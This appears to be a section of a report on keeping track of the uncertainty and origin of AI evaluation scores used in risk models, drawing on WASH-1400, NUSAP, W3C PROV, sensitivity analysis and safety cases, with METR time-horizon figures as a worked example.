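| Who ran the test, and when? | The developer, on 20 May 2026 |
| How uncertain is the score? | The 95% interval is about 55% to 69% |
| Could someone repeat the test exactly? | No, because the temperature is missing |
| How well do human experts do? | None |
| Do the questions resemble the work an attacker would have to do? | None |
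| Which risk estimates have used this score? | None |

If Examplelab followed STREAM, its report would include the experts' scores and its reasons for thinking that LabFix is relevant to a threat. The modeller would still have to judge whether those reasons are good. Even if every field in the record were correct, 0.62 would not be the probability that a novice rescues a failed experiment.

These formats also cover benchmarks better than uplift trials with people, even though the trials produce the results closest to what a risk model needs. The first version of STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, and the network's guidance covers neither these trials nor the interpretation of results.

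A corrected record would not update calculations that had already used the 0.62. People could find those calculations only if they had also kept records of them.

### Cost, secrecy and copying errors

Filling in records takes time, and AI companies often test models under pressure to release them. Ghosh and colleagues note that forms testers must complete by hand have not caught on. *Every Eval Ever* therefore has converters that create records from the logs of three widely used testing programs. Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every test in the database with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000, excluding the extra cost of agentic tests.

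Someone has to write the part of a STREAM report that explains why a test is relevant to a threat, because a converter can't. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. That seems a small burden for a company that is using the test to justify releasing a model. Accepting incomplete records makes more sense for a database of old scores, since many of the missing settings may be impossible to recover.

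Some details could help an attacker or a competitor. STREAM lets developers withhold these details from the public if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms what it saw. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public has to trust the independent body, as with METR's study of Anthropic.

Publishing test questions could also leak them into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a single sample question reveals far less than the whole test, and that developers can black out dangerous details such as the name of a pathogen. *Every Eval Ever* reveals more than a sample if contributors upload the individual answers, because that file includes the questions. The file can also include a code calculated from the text of each question and its correct answer, which changes if the text changes. In principle, two testers could compare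 these codes to confirm that they had used the same secret questions. But the current format requires the text as well, so they would have to compare the codes outside the database.

The objection about records that outsiders fill in is harder to answer. Much of the database consists of scores copied from papers or leaderboards. The automatic checks confirm that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, but they wouldn't detect a contributor typing 84.8 instead of 48.8. Batzner and colleagues expect errors and rely on contributors and maintainers to find them. Most records link to their source, so an analyst can check the few scores that matter most to a calculation against it.

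## Methods for carrying uncertainty and origin through a calculation

A record of a test run covers only one input to a risk calculation. An analyst who combines that input with several others also needs to carry its uncertainty and origin through to the answer. Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they first tried to calculate the risk of a serious reactor accident.

### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

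In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400. WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. With no core melts to count, it used event trees and fault trees to break the accident into smaller failures. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward into what might follow. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works back to its possible causes. The study team estimated the probability of each failure from test data, experience in other industries or expert judgement, then combined these figures to estimate the probability of a core melt and the harm it would do.

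The NRC announced a study's estimate that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, so in 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, including some of the study's critics and defenders, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound but the error ranges "greatly understated". The study team had given its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of 5. The reviewers thought this was too small, but they couldn't produce a better number or tell whether the probability itself was too high or too low.

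One of their examples is the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, all fail. The study team had two models. In the first, the rods fail independently, which gives a probability of 10⁻¹². In the second, one rod failure in a hundred takes the others with it, which gives 10⁻⁶. To get a single figure, the team assumed that the true value followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) centred between the two models. With an ordinary bell curve, the answer would have been about 500 times higher:

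log-normal: √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

normal: (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The reviewers saw no reason to prefer the log-normal curve. The team then used 10⁻⁹ in later steps without the million-fold range behind it.

An error range that is too narrow can also make the estimated average risk too low. WASH-1400 gave medians, and some readers took them for means. If the 90% interval of a log-normal distribution runs from one-fifth of the median to five times the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. With a factor of 30 instead of 5, the mean is 8.5 times the median, so the expected harm is more than five times higher for the same published median.

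The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt tenfold, but many of the others had no such device in 1975.

Few readers could have discovered any of this. The full report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and Lewis and colleagues found it extremely difficult to follow a calculation from the main text through the appendices. Most of the public and most policymakers read only the executive summary. The reviewers described its tone as generally soothing and found that it did not emphasize the uncertainty enough. The summary compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from other causes, such as car crashes and hurricanes, although a reactor accident can also cause cancers years later.

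### How the NRC responded

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent Congress the policy statement. The statement's reasons were that the summary could give readers misplaced confidence in the estimates and a more favourable view of reactor risk than the study warranted. The NRC also stopped regarding the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

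It still allowed staff to use the study to compare accident sequences or reactor designs, if they took the criticisms into account. It also required that the Lewis review and the policy statement be attached to future copies, so that nobody would receive the numbers without the critique.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tried to find out where people had already used the WASH-1400 study. According to the transcript of its *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), NRC offices had gone through their letters and licensing actions. The staff reported "no undue reliance" on the study but could not rule out isolated misuse. In January the commission ordered a further review of past and pending decisions. People had to do all this work by reading files, because nobody had kept a list of which decisions used which numbers.

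The staff and commissioners also disagreed about what the Lewis review allowed. Its findings seemed to support using the probabilities to rank accidents, but Lewis had told the commissioners he was personally moving away from that view. If one probability could be wrong by a factor of 100, he didn't see how anyone could rank it against another. His point applies to any ranking based on point estimates, including rankings of AI models.

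The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks after the NRC's statement. A valve stuck open, coolant leaked out, and the operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits WASH-1400 with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident and reports that the study's credibility recovered.

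Later nuclear practice dealt with several of the reviewers' complaints. From 1988 the NRC asked operators to examine each plant for its own weaknesses. In 1990 it published a study of five plants, NUREG-1150, which used panels of experts and documented their reasoning. The analysts drew a value for each uncertain input from its range, calculated the risk, and repeated this many times, so the ranges carried through to the result. Industry standards later added independent peer review.

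### NUSAP: a score for how a number came about

Drawing values from a range works only if someone can state the range. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree), a notation that records how far to trust a number and its stated range. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, and the pedigree is a score for how the number was produced.

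A common version of the pedigree table has four columns. The "proxy" column records how closely the thing measured matches what the user cares about. The others cover the evidence, the method, and whether anyone has checked the result independently.

| Score | Proxy | Evidence | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice | Checked against independent measurements of the same thing |
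| 3 | Good fit | Small sample of direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Checked against independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, with limited agreement on reliability | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak or indirect check |
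| 0 | No clear relation | Speculation | No discernible rigour | No check |

Suppose an analyst wants to use METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR got by fitting a curve to the model's results on timed tasks, as a measure of its ability in real software projects. The NUSAP record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 12 |
| Unit | Hours of skilled human work, for tasks the model completes half the time |
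| Spread | 5.3 to 66 hours (95% interval) |
| Assessment | Very noisy and probably too high |
| Pedigree | Proxy 2, evidence 2, method 2, validation 1 |

The proxy score is 2 because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. The evidence score is also 2 because METR estimated most of the human completion times for its longest tasks. The method has a published description, but it also has critics. The validation score is only 1 because the success rates OpenAI published for its own research tasks come from a different set of models and a different kind of work.

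These scores depend on what the number is used for. For a claim about METR's own tasks, the proxy score would be 4. An analyst who copies a pedigree from another report therefore has to check that the report used the number for the same purpose.

NUSAP has no formula for combining the pedigrees of several inputs. An analyst can list the weakest inputs next to the result, or plot each input's pedigree against its influence on the result to see which inputs are both weak and influential.

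### W3C PROV: finding everything that depends on a number

NUSAP describes a number but doesn't track where people have used it. An analyst can track that with PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three basic categories: entities, such as a dataset or a report; activities, such as a calculation; and agents, such as the people, organisations or programs responsible. Links between them record which activity used or produced an entity, which agent carried out the activity, and which earlier entities the result came from.

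To record a forecast based on the 12-hour figure, an analyst would do the following:

1. Give each input an identifier: METR's horizon, a doubling time of four months, and the 167-hour threshold for a month of work.
2. Record the calculation as an activity, with the analyst as its agent. Here it is 4 × log₂(167 / 12), or 15.2 months. Counting from February 2026, the forecast is May 2027.
3. Link the forecast to its inputs.
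4. Add the same kind of link for everything that uses the forecast or one of its inputs.

In PROV's text notation, leaving out the setup lines and the fixed threshold, the links between results look like this:

```
wasDerivedFrom(ex:forecast, ex:horizon)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:forecast, ex:doubling-time)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:briefing, ex:forecast)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:safeguard-check, ex:horizon)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:tenfold-growth, ex:doubling-time)
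```

The briefing is an invented memo to officials that quotes the forecast. The safeguard check applies the invented rule from earlier, which requires extra safeguards above 10 hours. The last entry is how long the horizon would take to grow tenfold.

Now the analyst decides to count only METR's private tasks, which lowers the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The analyst adds this figure as a new version and keeps the old one. A program then follows the links from the old horizon to everything derived from it.

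| Output | Old result | Flagged? | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a 167-hour horizon | May 2027 | Yes | August 2027 |
| Briefing for officials | "By mid-2027" | Yes, through the forecast | Its author has to revise it |
| Safeguard check | Above 10 hours | Yes | Below 10 hours |
| Time for tenfold growth | 13.3 months | No | 13.3 months |

PROV only defines the format, so somebody has to write the program that searches the links. A flag means only that an output may be out of date, not that the change matters. The briefing is two steps from METR's figure and might not mention METR, so without a flag its author would be the least likely to hear about the change.

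The program can find only the links that people have recorded. If the analyst had estimated the four-month doubling time partly from the Opus 4.6 result, the doubling time would need its own link to the horizon so that the program would also flag the tenfold-growth figure. Without that link, the analyst would correct one input and leave the same error in another. The AI Futures Project's update carried this risk because the Opus 4.6 result affected three of its inputs.

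### Deciding which missing facts to recover

Old figures often come without some of their conditions, and an analyst rarely has time to track down all the missing ones. A sensitivity analysis can help the analyst decide which to look for first. In the simplest kind, the analyst varies one input at a time across its plausible range and records how much the result changes. The next table shows this analysis for the May 2027 forecast, using METR's published alternatives.

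| Missing fact | Effect on the forecast | Work needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 12 hours is a 50% or an 80% horizon | 13 months | Minutes, on METR's website |
| Whether the doubling time covers the years since 2019 or only since 2024 | 13 months | Minutes, on METR's website |
| Whether the horizon includes the public tasks | 3 months | Minutes, in METR's notes |
| Measured human times for the 26 long tasks without them | Perhaps 3 months | At least 208 hours of expert work |
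| Whether the figure predates METR's March correction | Up to 1.3 months | Minutes, in METR's log |

It makes sense to start with the success rate and the period used to estimate the doubling time, because they matter most and are quick to look up. Measuring the human times would take much longer. Each of the 26 tasks lasts at least eight hours, so the total would be at least 208 hours even if one expert completed each task on the first try. That is too much work for a single forecast, but it could be worthwhile for METR, whose figures go into many forecasts.

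Whether any of this is worth doing depends on the decision. If an official only needs to know whether the forecast date is before 2030, no single fact in the table would change the answer. But either of the top two facts could change next year's budget if the date determines it.

Changing one input at a time can miss combined effects. Starting from the model's 80% horizon adds about 13 months to the forecast, and using METR's slow doubling time instead of four months adds about 9. Making both changes adds 31 months rather than the sum of 22, because the formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings. An analyst can capture such effects by varying all the inputs together, as NUREG-1150 did.

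### Safety cases: stating what would defeat a claim

Even an up-to-date forecast can fail to support a decision based on it. A safety case addresses this problem with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms need one to operate.

A company writes its main claim first, then divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also lists the defeaters, which are findings that would make a claim false or break its connection to the evidence. For example, a company might claim that a model cannot do a week of software work on its own, and cite a 50% time horizon below 40 hours as evidence. Three possible defeaters are:

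- the interval extends above 40 hours;
- the testers did not get the model's best performance;
- attackers would be satisfied with a success rate below 50%.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the point estimate of 12 hours would support the claim, but the interval extends to 66 hours, which would defeat it. Writing down the defeater in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the interval doesn't matter.

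Most safety cases are documents that people update occasionally. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose connecting the claims in a safety case to measurements that a computer can check, so that a new test result can trigger a review. PROV links could help by showing which evidence depends on a changed figure, but someone would still have to decide whether the claim holds.

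Test developers could help by stating the limits of their tests. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 AI safety benchmarks come with a statement of their blind spots, so a company citing one of the others would have to work out many of the defeaters itself.

A safety case is also limited by the list of dangers it considers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that safety cases do not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to supply this information to safety cases. This division of labour seems right, because a company can write a convincing argument against the dangers it thought of, and a separate search for scenarios may find others.

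### Use in AI risk models

SaferAI, the research group where most of the team behind that paper works, has tried quantitative modelling on nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Its models divide each attack into steps, as WASH-1400 did with accidents. For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete each step with an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, and a simulation carried the ranges through to the estimate of annual damage.

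The uncertainty about damage grew as the assumed AI model became more capable, because the experts had no experience of such models. Central estimates alone would not have shown this. The result was also much more sensitive to scores on BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, than to scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. This gives test designers a reason to build more tests like BountyBench.

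Questioning the experts about this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. SaferAI has not yet compared the results with real attacks. Its models also treat the risk factors as independent, the same assumption that produced the figure of 10⁻¹² for the control rods. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

### Evidence that the methods work

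The best evidence that this kind of analysis changes decisions comes from individual cases. WASH-1400 found that a check valve problem was the main contributor to the core melt probability of one reactor type. According to Lewis and colleagues, the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. The Lewis review also shows that outsiders can find serious errors in a risk model when its assumptions are written down, though the review took seven experts a year. Neither case has a comparison group, so someone might have found the same faults in another way.

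There seems to be no controlled study of whether NUSAP or PROV leads analysts to catch more errors or make different decisions. A simple trial could test PROV. Researchers could give two groups the same set of linked calculations, with PROV links for only one group, then correct one input and count how many of the affected results each group found. The group with links would probably be faster, but the more useful finding would be how often it missed a result because a link was absent.

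Safety cases have at least one well-documented failure. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and left about 40% of the hazards open. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork.

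### Judgement, neglect and too many caveats

Pedigree scores are judgements too. Another analyst might give METR's figure one point more in every column, raising the total from 7 to 11 out of 16. Adding the scores is also questionable, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Lewis and colleagues answered a similar complaint about WASH-1400's use of expert opinion by saying that such opinions can be accurate, as betting odds on horse races are over the long run, but that analysts must identify them clearly and define their limits. For pedigrees, this means publishing each score with its reason and, ideally, scores from several people. Readers can dispute a validation score of 1 much more easily than an unexplained impression that METR's figure is unreliable.

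The Nimrod case supports a different worry, that people can complete a record and then ignore it. WASH-1400 had an enormous record, but most readers read no further than the summary, so more documentation would not have helped them. The NRC's rule that the critique must accompany every copy was a better remedy, because readers did not have to look for the critique. An automatic flag works the same way, provided that someone is responsible for responding to it.

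A long list of caveats might also keep decision-makers from acting. The NRC avoided this in 1979 by specifying acceptable uses of WASH-1400 as well as listing its faults. Staff could use it to compare designs, but could not treat its probabilities as the principal basis for a regulatory decision. A risk modeller could do the same for the 12-hour figure, for example by allowing it in a forecast with a range of a year or more but not as the sole test of whether a model needs safeguards. Sensitivity analysis can show which caveats could change the decision, and the rest can go in an appendix.

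Some officials may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. Participants read facts on topics such as unemployment and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments measured trust rather than decisions, so they don't settle whether officials would act differently. They suggest that printing "5.3 to 66 hours" next to "12 hours" would lower METR's credibility very little.
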